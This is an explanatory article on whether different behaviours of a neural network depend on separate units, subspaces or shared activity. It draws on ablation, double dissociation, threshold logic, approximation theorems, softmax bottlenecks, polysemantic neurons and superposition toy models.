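# Do different behaviours of a neural network need different internal units?

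## What "different internal units" can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple elements with weighted connections between them. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, translate, play board games and write text, and one large network often does several of these jobs. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on examples are close to the right ones. Usually nobody decides in advance which element will do what, so if a trained network can both translate a sentence and add two numbers, it is an open question whether separate parts do the two jobs or the same parts do both.

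Neuroscientists were asking this question about brains more than a century before artificial networks existed. For artificial networks, the question also matters in practice, because an engineer who knows that a behaviour has its own part can inspect or delete that part and leave the rest alone. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often concluded too quickly that a network has no separate parts, because they looked for them only among single elements.

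### Units, directions and features

Each element of the network is usually called a unit, or neuron. A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. For any one input to the network, the values of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so two units give a plane and four thousand give a space of four thousand dimensions.

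A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of units, such as equal parts of the first and the second. A single unit is also a direction, with all the weight on that unit. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions, so the activation vector is the sum of each feature's direction multiplied by its current value. They present this as a hypothesis with good evidence behind it. They are less sure what should count as a feature, and they give three working definitions without committing to any. Directions are appealing partly because a later unit can pick one out by taking a weighted sum, which units already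 do. The weights that extract a signal in this way are its readout.

In some layers, there is no reason to single out units from the other directions that can carry a feature. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. If an invertible linear transformation is applied to these lists and the reverse transformation is built into the next weights, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate has changed its meaning. This generally doesn't work in a layer where a function such as the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so features there are somewhat more likely to line up with units, though they don't have to.

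Ablation means removing or replacing some activity inside the network to see which behaviour gets worse. Silencing a unit means setting its value to zero. To remove a direction, the experimenter rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates, one of which measures the amount of that direction. The experimenter then sets that coordinate to zero and converts the vector back.

### Four claims in one question

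Somebody who holds that translation and addition need different internal units may mean any of four things.

The claim may be that different behaviours need different kinds of unit. The units used for translation would then have to follow a different rule from those used for addition, for instance by multiplying their inputs instead of summing them.

The claim may instead be only that translation and addition use different units, even if all the units are alike. With this unit-level separation, silencing every unit that matters to translation would leave addition unaffected.

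Under subspace-level separation, the jobs share units but use different directions across them. No unit is specific to translation, but one can still remove the directions translation uses without affecting addition.

Finally, the two jobs may need only different activity in the same units, with no unit or direction that serves one job alone. For example, two units in a layer might each hold a number, and later layers might compute the larger number at one output unit and the smaller at another. Each output depends on both numbers, so removing either unit, or any direction across the pair, damages both outputs. The outputs themselves are separate units, so any answer applies to a particular layer rather than to the whole network.

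Because a unit is itself a direction, computations that use disjoint sets of units also use different subspaces. The reverse does not hold, since computations in different subspaces can share units. Saha and colleagues think much confusion starts when people find that single units are not specialised and conclude that the computation has no separate parts. Calling a network's code distributed, Hinton's (1986) term for representations that consist of patterns of activity, does not settle whether it has separate parts either. Saha and colleagues point out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every unit and leave their subspaces intact, while another distributed code may have no subspace that serves one computation and not the other.

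### Two signals on two units

A layer of two units is enough to show how jobs can share all their units and still be separable. Let the layer carry two signals, s and t, with the values 2 and 3 on some input. The signal s adds equally to both units. The signal t adds to the first and subtracts from the second. The activation vector is

h = s(1, 1) + t(1, −1) = 2(1, 1) + 3(1, −1) = (5, −1).

(A ReLU unit never goes below zero, so these cannot be ReLU units. Take the fixed function to be one that returns its input unchanged.)

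Neither unit holds s or t. The first holds their sum and the second their difference. A later layer can nevertheless recover both signals exactly:

(h₁ + h₂)/2 = (5 − 1)/2 = 2 = s

(h₁ − h₂)/2 = (5 + 1)/2 = 3 = t

Suppose one job depends only on s and another only on t. Silencing the first unit turns the vector into (0, −1), and the readouts return −0.5 and 0.5, so both jobs fail. Silencing the second unit gives (5, 0), and both readouts return 2.5, which is again wrong for both jobs. In each case, both readouts are off by half the silenced unit's value, so damaging one unit always disturbs both signals equally. An experimenter who worked only on units would report that the two jobs share everything.

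Removing the direction (1, 1), by contrast, subtracts 2(1, 1) and leaves (3, −3). The readouts are then 0 and 3, so the signal s is gone and t is unchanged. Removing (1, −1) instead leaves (2, 2), with readouts of 2 and 0. The two jobs therefore have subspace-level separation but no unit-level separation.

If s and t stand for unrelated features, say French text and dogs, then each of the two units is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a nearly identical case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications. Two features start with a unit each, and the pair of directions is then rotated by 45 degrees. Every unit now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original. On their account, the units look polysemantic because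 of the coordinates used to describe the layer. It also depends on which properties we choose to call features. If we had chosen the sum s + t and the difference s − t, each unit would respond to only one feature.

Superposition means representing more features than the layer has dimensions. This example has two signals in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. Adding a third signal u, with the value 4, to the first unit only would create it. The vector becomes (9, −1), and the old readouts return 4 where s is 2, and 5 where t is 3, because each now includes half of u. This kind of error is called interference. When the direction of one feature overlaps with those of others, reading it also picks up some of whatever else is active. Changing the weights cannot remove the interference for all three signals at once, because two numbers do not determine three unknowns that vary freely.

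Superposition can still be worthwhile if the features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which one dimension stores two on-off features as the first minus the second. A positive value means that the first feature is present, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. This fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one in ten thousand. The readout has to be nonlinear, because a linear one leaves half of each feature's variation unexplained, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on sparse features and found that the networks developed superposition on their own.

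So superposition produces polysemantic units, but their presence doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary entry by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that makes the same point.

### Different outputs, different states

Logic can answer a small part of the question without any examination of a network. If a deterministic network with fixed weights gives different outputs for two inputs, those inputs must have produced different activation vectors in the last layer before the output. This is because the output is g(h), where h is that layer's activation vector and g is a fixed function, so two inputs with the same h would have the same output. The same argument applies to any earlier layer, as long as everything that reaches the output passes through that layer.

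A chatbot usually picks each word at random, using probabilities that the network has computed. The same state can therefore lead to different words, so the argument applies to the probabilities rather than to the chosen word. In a network with memory, the state has to include whatever the network carried over from earlier steps. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because different states can produce the same output. For example, the readout for s returns 2 from both of the vectors (5, −1) and (2, 2).

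This guarantees only a difference of state. For example, a network with a single unit that doubles its input turns 1 into 2 and 3 into 6. Its state is different each time, even though the network can't be divided into parts.

Subspace-level separation requires that the same subspace carry translation for the full range of sentences the network translates, and that removing it leave addition working. The difference between two activation vectors is itself a direction, but a direction that separates one pair of inputs need not meet this requirement. The doubling unit, for example, has only one direction, which every input uses. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network that translates and adds has separate subspaces for the two tasks.

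### Damage as evidence for separate parts

Researchers usually study the effects of damage, hoping to find a double dissociation, in which one injury harms task A but spares task B, and another harms B but spares A. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea to the physician Bouillaud, who in 1825 called two activities functionally separate if each can be disrupted without disrupting the other. The textbook case, used as an example in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is language after brain injury. Patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

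A double dissociation requires two injuries because a single injury that impairs one task and spares another doesn't show that the tasks use different tissue. In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Davies (2010) discusses the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined the term in 1955. Teuber considered lesions of the temporal lobes that impair discrimination by sight but not by touch. Sight may have its own tissue there, or the two tasks may share tissue and the visual one may be easier to disrupt. Karl Lashley had described something similar in rats. Any cortical lesion above 15 per cent impaired their habit of running a complex maze, while their habit of running a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50 per cent.

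The evidence changes if a second patient, with a lesion elsewhere, fails at touch but passes at sight. The first patient's failure at sight indicates that sight depends on the first site, and the second patient's success at sight indicates that it does not depend on the second. The second patient's failure at touch is also evidence that touch is not simply the hardier task, since damage that ruins the hardier task should ruin the fragile one too. The same reasoning, with the tasks exchanged, indicates that touch depends on the second site and not on the first.

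*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof, credited to Schmidt and Biafora, of part of this reasoning. The proof assumes that one quantity drives two measures and that neither measure falls when the quantity rises. If the first measure is higher in condition 1 than in condition 2, the quantity must be higher in condition 1. If the second measure is higher in condition 2, the quantity must be higher in condition 2. Both cannot be true, so a double dissociation rules out a single shared quantity of this type.

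A double dissociation is evidence of separate abilities only if one compares the patients with each other on each task. Bates and colleagues show that comparing tasks within each patient can mislead. Suppose two patients differ only in how much of some general resource they have left. The first has 75 per cent and the second has 30 per cent. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On another, it holds up until about 30 per cent of the resource has gone and then drops steeply. The first patient does better on the second task and the second patient does better on the first, which looks like two separate abilities. Yet the second patient is worse than the first at both tasks, and the loss of a single resource explains all their scores.

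Even a clean double dissociation does not rule out every shared mechanism. Davies treats the step from a double dissociation to separate parts as an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could in principle replace it. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater disputes the general use of this inference with a case in which the mechanisms of the two tasks overlap almost completely.

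Artificial networks suit this kind of experiment better than patients do, because the experimenter can choose the damage, undo it, and test the same network again with different damage. The experimenter can also remove a direction as easily as a unit, and Saha and colleagues use this flexibility in a ranked series of tests. In the two-unit layer, silencing units disturbs both signals equally, so there is no dissociation. Removing the direction (1, 1) in one test and (1, −1) in another produces a perfect double dissociation.

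## Many functions from one kind of unit

We can test with pencil and paper whether different behaviours need different kinds of unit. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) worked with idealised nerve cells that all follow the same rule. A cell fires if and only if enough of its excitatory connections, and none of its inhibitory ones, were active one time step earlier. The cells differ only in their thresholds and connections. They also held that real nervous impulses differ only in time and place.

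One of their examples is a net that reproduces an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin only for a moment feels hot, whereas one that stays feels cold from the start. In the net, the cell for heat fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cell for cold fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. The cold receptor can therefore set off two opposite sensations, although the cells that produce them are all of one kind.

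Apart from delays, the net uses only three operations: "A or B", "A and B", and "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that these are enough to build every logical expression about earlier inputs that is false when all its inputs are off. Plain NOT fails that condition because it would require a cell to fire when nothing excites it.

### Logic from thresholds

A slightly more general threshold unit removes this restriction. It ignores timing and allows negative weights and thresholds. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

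| Function | Weights | Threshold | Sums that make the unit fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 or 2 |
| NOT | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. No single threshold unit can compute it. The unit would have to fire when either input is on alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed the threshold θ, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The unit must also stay off when both inputs are off, so θ ≥ 0, and therefore 2θ ≥ θ. But then w₁ + w₂ > θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, where XOR is false.

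Three units are enough to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The first unit computes OR and the second computes AND. The third adds the OR result with weight 1 and the AND result with weight −1, and fires if the sum is above 0.5. If exactly one input is on, the sum is 1 − 0 = 1, so the third unit fires. If both are on, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, and if neither is on, it is 0 − 0 = 0, so the unit doesn't fire in either case.

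A similar construction works for every Boolean function, a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of on-off inputs. The network has one unit for each row of the function's truth table whose output is 1. For the row (1, 0, 1), the unit has weights 1, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5. Its sum is 2 on that row and at most 1 on every other row, so it fires only for that row. A final OR unit fires if any of these units fires. All the units are of the same kind, though there can be very many of them, since twenty inputs give over a million rows.

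The units don't even need different weights. A unit with weights −1 and −1 and a threshold of −1.5 computes NAND, which is false only if both inputs are on. In 1913, the logician Henry Sheffer published a proof that every Boolean function can be built from this one operation. To get XOR from inputs A and B, one copy of the unit computes N = NAND(A, B), two more compute NAND(A, N) and NAND(B, N), and a fourth takes the NAND of those two results. All four copies have the same weights and threshold, so only the wiring makes this network compute XOR. This network is quite different from the earlier one for XOR, and McCulloch and Pitts point out that infinitely many nets realise any given expression.

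The units can all be of one kind, but the function they share has to be nonlinear. If every unit returned its weighted sum unchanged, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. Such a sum cannot compute XOR, because if it is 0 with both inputs off and 1 with only one on, it must be 2 with both on, where XOR is 0.

McCulloch and Pitts also compared variants of their rule, including one in which an inhibitory connection only raises a cell's threshold instead of blocking the cell altogether. They proved that nets using this variant can produce the same results as nets using the original rule, though perhaps with different delays.

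### One unit that switches between functions

A unit can also change its function while its weights stay fixed. An example is a unit that fires when x₁ + x₂ + c exceeds 1.5, where c is an extra on-off input that indicates the context.

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum when c = 0 | Output | Sum when c = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
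| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A unit that turns on when at least two of its three binary inputs (a, b and c) are on computes a AND b when c = 0, and a OR b when c = 1. Silencing the unit destroys both functions, so it has no separate AND part. It can be described as computing one function of three inputs if we treat c as data, or two functions of a and b if we treat c as an instruction. Both descriptions are correct.

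The context input can only shift the threshold, which limits the functions one unit can switch between. AND requires positive weights, because turning on the second input has to lift the sum above the threshold. NOR, which is true only if both inputs are off, requires negative weights. No value of c changes the sign of a weight, so a network that switches between AND and NOR needs more units, though they can still be of the same kind. For instance, the network can compute both functions and use the context to let only one result through.

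### Many outputs from two units

Linear units, which return their weighted sums unchanged, cannot compute XOR, but two of them are enough to select among any number of outputs. Each of n outputs has a readout vector of length 1, and these vectors are spaced at equal angles around a circle. An output's score is the dot product of its readout vector with h, the vector of the two units' activations. The network selects the output with the highest score.

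Suppose that h has length 1 and points along one of the readout vectors. That output then scores 1, and an output at an angle φ from it scores cos φ. The nearest competitors are at an angle of 2π/n, so the winner's margin is

1 − cos(2π/n).

This margin is 0.293 for 8 outputs and 0.0020 for 100. For large n it is close to 2π²/n², so doubling the number of outputs cuts the margin to about a quarter. More outputs therefore require the direction of h to be more precise. With 8 outputs, h can turn by up to 22.5 degrees before a different output becomes the largest, but with 100 it can turn by only 1.8 degrees. Making h about 148 times longer would restore the margin of 0.293 for 100 outputs, but h would still have to be within 1.8 degrees of the right direction.

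Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove a related result for language models, whose outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). Two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in any context its correct probability, to any desired accuracy, however large the vocabulary. Actual models use far more. The ones Godey and Artzi trained had output layers with up to 4,096 dimensions for 49,152 tokens. If that many tokens were spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the winning score would exceed its nearest rivals by only about 8 billionths, and rounding to ordinary 32-bit numbers would make them equal.

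The circle lets any output win, but it limits how the others can rank. If "tea" and "gravel" are neighbours on it, then whenever "tea" wins, the runner-up must be "gravel" or the neighbour on the other side. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, show that three outputs on two units can rank in all six orders, but four outputs can rank in only 12 of the 24. Changing the weights changes which orders are possible, but not how many.

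Researchers call this kind of restriction the softmax bottleneck, after the softmax function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Yang and colleagues described it in 2018 in terms of whole probability distributions. The model's scores form a table with one row per context and one column per token. If the activation vector has D dimensions, every row is a weighted sum of the same D lists of numbers, so the table has at most D independent rows. Converting the scores to log probabilities adds at most one more. If the table of true log probabilities has more than D + 1 independent rows, no weights can reproduce it exactly.

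A badly placed readout vector can also make an output impossible. If we add a ninth vector at the centre of a circle of eight, its score is always 0, and some output on the circle scores higher unless h is also zero. The same problem affects any vector inside the polygon formed by the others, because its score is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the highest. Grivas and colleagues checked 150 public models for tokens that can never score highest. They found some in 13 translation models, but nearly all of them were rare or garbled, so the effect on translation should be small.

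The limits are much tighter if several outputs have to be on at once, as when a program assigns several diagnostic codes to one hospital record. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, count an output as on if its score is above zero. They use a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. With n outputs on d units, the number of on-off combinations within reach is at most

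2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Three outputs on two units reach 6 of the 8 combinations, and eight outputs on two units reach at most 16 of 256. Real data can fall outside the limit. Grivas and colleagues trained a layer with 50 units for 8,921 medical codes, and no input whatever could make it produce one set of seven codes that occurred in the test data.

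Sparsity reduces the number of units needed, as it did with superposition. If at most k outputs are on together, 2k + 1 units are enough to produce every such combination, with readout weights made of sines and cosines. For k = 1, these are the two units of the circle plus a third that raises or lowers all the scores equally. When the third unit lowers the scores until only the highest is above zero, exactly one output is on. No record in the medical data has more than 80 codes, so 161 units would be enough for all 8,921 codes. These counts are for linear readouts, and separate bounds apply to computing many nonlinear functions with shared units.

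### Continuous functions and narrow networks

Pixel values and word embeddings are continuous, so Boolean functions cover only part of what networks do. The universal approximation theorems, which Cybenko and, separately, Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989, cover continuous functions. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any permitted error ε > 0. Then there is a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, whose output

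a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

stays within ε of f(x) for every x in the set. N is the number of hidden units, and σ is the fixed function that they all share. Later proofs extended the result to functions σ that are not polynomials, as *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (2023) recounts.

Threshold units with a single input show why this works. Each unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, and its output weight sets the height of the resulting step in the network's output. Together, the steps form a staircase, and narrower steps follow a continuous curve more closely. Ten equal steps can approximate x² between 0 and 1 with an error below 0.1, and a hundred can bring the error below 0.01.

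The theorem also applies to a network that performs several tasks. If one of the inputs indicates the task, then translation and addition are parts of a single function, and units of one kind can approximate that function like any other.

Nothing in the theorem limits N, which led researchers to ask how few units per layer suffice if the network can have any number of layers. According to Lin and Jegelka (2018), in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, one is enough in a residual network, where each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Their block turns a list x of d numbers into

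x + V·ReLU(U·x + u),

where U and V each contain d weights and u is a constant. For any function whose absolute value has a finite integral, some stack of these blocks brings the total error, integrated over all inputs, below any chosen value.

The addition lets a block with a single ReLU unit produce a peak. For one input x, the block x − 2·ReLU(x − 1) equals x up to 1 and 2 − x after that, so its output rises and then falls. A plain network with one ReLU unit per layer cannot do this, because the first unit's output either never falls or never rises as x increases, and every later layer preserves this property. A plain network can produce a peak with two units in the same layer, as in ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

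Lin and Jegelka's proof uses such folds repeatedly. For a single input, the blocks first build a staircase from left to right, with each step higher than the one before. Because the steps differ in height, later blocks can move each one separately to its proper value, starting from the top. With more inputs, the steps become cells of a grid. The number of blocks grows with the number of cells, which rises exponentially with the number of inputs for a given grid spacing.

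Plain ReLU networks with more inputs also need a minimum width. Lu and colleagues showed in 2017 that d + 4 units per layer are enough for universal approximation with d inputs and one output. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) describes this result as the first of its kind. Also in 2017, Hanin and Sellke lowered the figure to d + 1 for continuous functions. With only d units per layer, universal approximation fails at any depth. For example, a network with two inputs and two units per layer cannot mark out a disc, because the region where its output is positive has either no area or infinite area.

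Lin and Jegelka trained both types of network to separate a disc from a ring around it. The plain networks, with two units per layer, did not improve with depth. The residual networks, with one unit per block, learned a closed boundary once they had two hidden layers. This comparison somewhat favours the residual networks, because the addition carries both inputs past the single unit. Lin and Jegelka acknowledge that one could count the d inputs carried forward as extra units, for a total width of d + 1, though with far fewer connections than a plain network of that width.

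Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, found that the exact minimum width for plain ReLU networks is the larger of d_x + 1 and d_y when the error only has to be small overall. Here d_x and d_y are the numbers of inputs and outputs. If the error has to be small at every point, this width is not always enough for ReLU units alone, but it is enough if the network can also contain threshold units. A second kind of unit can therefore reduce the width needed, although a wider network of ReLU units could do the same job.

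The number of jobs does not appear in the formula. If one additional input selects the job, d_x rises by one, so the minimum width rises by at most one, however many jobs there are. But the extra jobs may require many more layers.

### A deep network in one physical element

A single physical object can serve as every unit of a deep network, at different times. Stelzer, Röhm and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks using a Single Neuron*, describe a nonlinear element whose output returns to it through several delay loops. They divide time into intervals, one for each layer, and divide each interval into N short slots, one for each unit. The element's state during a slot is that unit's value. A loop with the right delay carries this value to a slot in the next interval, and the loop's strength at that moment serves as the weight. Connecting every unit to every unit in the next layer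 takes 2N − 1 loops, one for each possible delay between slots in neighbouring intervals. Adding layers takes more time but no more loops.

Stelzer and colleagues simulated this system numerically and did not build the device. With 100 slots per layer and 100 loops, about half the full number, the simulated system correctly classified 98.5 per cent of handwritten digits but only 51.4 per cent of small colour photographs in ten categories. Separate stages outside the element prepared the input and computed the final output.

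Impulses in McCulloch and Pitts's networks differ in time and place, whereas here they differ only in time. Destroying the element would end every behaviour, but an experimenter could silence one time slot or remove a direction across several. If a unit is a term in the calculation rather than a piece of hardware, each time slot counts as a separate unit, and two behaviours could still depend on different units.

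### What weights can do and what training finds

Of the results above, only those for the disc, the image tests and the models that Grivas and colleagues examined depend on training. McCulloch and Pitts built their nets by hand. The approximation theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradually adjusting the weights will reach them.

Godey and Artzi give an example of a network that did not reach suitable weights in training. They made up a language called SpamLang, in which every sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end. Suitable weights exist for any number of symbols, because the network only has to copy its input and two dimensions are enough to select the right output. They trained a network with 576 dimensions and 106 million weights, not counting embeddings. It learned small vocabularies without much trouble, but with 131,072 symbols it did not converge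 properly at any of the learning rates they tried (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights).

Godey and Artzi attribute the failure to the output layer. During training, corrections to the scores have to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. In several existing language models, they found that 95 to 99 per cent of the correction, measured by vector length, does not get through.

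*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the training data contained too few independent examples. Each symbol occurred about 300 times, but mostly as repeats within sequences of 64, so there were only about 4.9 independently drawn sequences per symbol. Murugan tested the effect of repetition on a simpler network, which had to learn an arbitrary partner for each symbol. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy with 128 sequences of length 1 per symbol, but only 26.6 per cent with two sequences of length 64, which have the same total number of positions. This makes the explanation plausible for the SpamLang failure, though a network that had learned to copy would not need many examples of every symbol. Under either explanation, suitable weights existed but training did not find them.

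One unit with fixed weights can compute both AND and OR, but training may still produce separate units for each function. The choice of activation function can affect whether this happens.

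## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Training often produces units that respond to several things with no obvious connection. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs by what they show. The unit, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Researchers had noticed such units before. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 about "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature. A 2017 article on feature visualisation, also led by Olah, popularised the observation with the example of a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Neuroscientists study a similar property in brains, called mixed selectivity.

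A unit can respond to inputs that look different without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a unit that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. Earlier units detect the two orientations separately and inhibit each other. Both orientations belong to one feature, a dog's head, whereas no ordinary concept covers a cat's legs and the front of a car.

### Ruling out a shared cue

Perhaps a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is detecting two round, shiny things side by side, which both have. It would then respond to a single feature, though an unusual one.

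Olah and colleagues tested this with feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly changes the pixels of an image to make a chosen unit more active. Photographs that excite a unit also contain much that is irrelevant to it, whereas everything in the finished image is there because it made the unit more active. For 4e:55, the method produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the unit were responding to a cue shared by cats and cars, the method should have produced some mixture of the two. This judgement depends on how people interpret the images, but a resemblance to headlights would not easily explain the furry legs.

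### How cats and cars still get different answers

A network can distinguish cats from cars even if some of its units can't, because its output depends on many units at once. Suppose a layer has three units, each of which responds to a different pair of three objects. Each object then activates a different pair of units, so the layer can distinguish all three objects even though no single unit can.

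| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can compute a cat score as unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3, which is 2 for a cat and 0 for a car or a boat. The car score is unit 1 + unit 3 − unit 2, and the boat score is unit 2 + unit 3 − unit 1. If a photograph shows both a cat and a car, and the activities they produce add up to (2, 1, 1), the cat and car scores are both 2 and the boat score is 0. But no unit responds only to cats. If we silence unit 1, a cat produces (0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), and the cat and boat scores are both 1.

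This example has as many units as objects, so exact readouts exist. InceptionV1 seems to represent more objects than it has units. One unit in a middle layer detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its part of the image and windows at the top. No unit in the next layer is as specific to cars. Olah and colleagues found that the weights spread the car signal over many units there, most of which mainly detect dogs.

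This finding counts against the explanation that units are polysemantic because the network cannot separate cars from dogs. The network already had a clean car signal, and the next set of weights mixed it with other things. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it frees units for other purposes. A later layer can still recover the dog signal accurately as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

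The idea of superposition already existed for word embeddings. Arora and colleagues proved in 2018, under a simplified model of how people produce text, that the embedding of a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per sense, with more common senses weighted more heavily. For InceptionV1, the evidence comes from the weights of one small part of the network. It shows that the network mixes cars with dogs, but not that the network has more features than units.

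### A trained model with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in InceptionV1, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its units. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features themselves. Their toy model has to fit n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover them:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is the list of n feature values. Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the m-dimensional space, and the activation vector is h = Wx. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, so the model uses the same directions to store the features and to read them. The bias b adds a constant to each readout before the ReLU is applied.

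In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²,

summed over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

In one experiment, a model had to fit 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 70 per cent as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the model stored the five most important features in a dimension each and did not store the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, along overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only when features were rarer still. Without the ReLU, the model stored only the five most important features, however rare the features were.

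We can see why rarity and importance both matter by returning to the two on-off features that share one dimension as the first minus the second. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. An error on the first costs 1 and an error on the second costs I, which is at most 1. If the dimension holds only the first feature, the model misses the second whenever it is present, at an average cost of Ip. If the two share it, the model misses both when they occur together, at an average cost of (1 + I)p². Sharing is cheaper if

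p < I/(1 + I).

Sharing therefore gives a lower loss for equally important features if each is present on fewer than half the inputs, as Shi and colleagues also calculate. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, each must be present on fewer than one input in eleven. When Elhage and colleagues trained models of this size, they found sharp boundaries between the solutions.

Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath that gives a third possible solution for two features that are both common and important. The model can give them the same direction, each with a weight of about 0.71, and so keep only their sum. A unit with these weights responds to both features, but no readout can separate them.

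Scherlis and colleagues (2022) studied a related model with a more exact threshold, which Shi and colleagues also describe. The threshold is a kurtosis of 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature's kurtosis is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average square. Above the threshold, features of middling importance can share dimensions. Otherwise, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. For example, if a feature is active with probability p and is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1/p, so it passes the threshold if it is active on fewer than a third of inputs.

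### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues also trained their model on five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active on 5 per cent of inputs. The five directions formed a regular pentagon. Suppose each direction has length 1 and the bias is −0.309. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 144° = −0.809.

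If exactly one feature is active, with the value 1, the readouts are as follows.

| Readout | Dot product | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The active feature | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Its two neighbours | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| The other two | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |

The model outputs only the right feature, but too weakly. The bias removes the interference with the neighbours, and the ReLU removes the rest. Training partly makes up for the weak signal by changing the lengths of the directions. For instance, with a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature with the value 1 would come back as exactly 1.

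Two active features can cause a much worse error. Call the features A, B, C, D and E in order around the pentagon, and let A and C both have the value 1. The readout for A is then

ReLU(1 − 0.809 − 0.309) = ReLU(−0.118) = 0,

and the readout for C is also 0. But the readout for B, which lies between them, is

ReLU(0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309) = 0.309.

The model misses both features that are present and detects one that is absent. This doesn't happen with neighbouring features. If A and B are both active, the output for each is 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1, and the other three outputs are 0.

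These errors are acceptable if they are rare enough. When each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one feature is active on 20 per cent of inputs. Two features 144 degrees apart are active, with no others, on about 1.1 per cent. If each feature is either on or off, the average squared error is about 0.044 per input. A model that stored two features perfectly and ignored the other three would have an error of 0.15. If each feature is active on only 1 per cent of inputs, pairs 144 degrees apart occur on 0.05 per cent. But if all five features were always active, their directions would cancel out and every readout would be 0.

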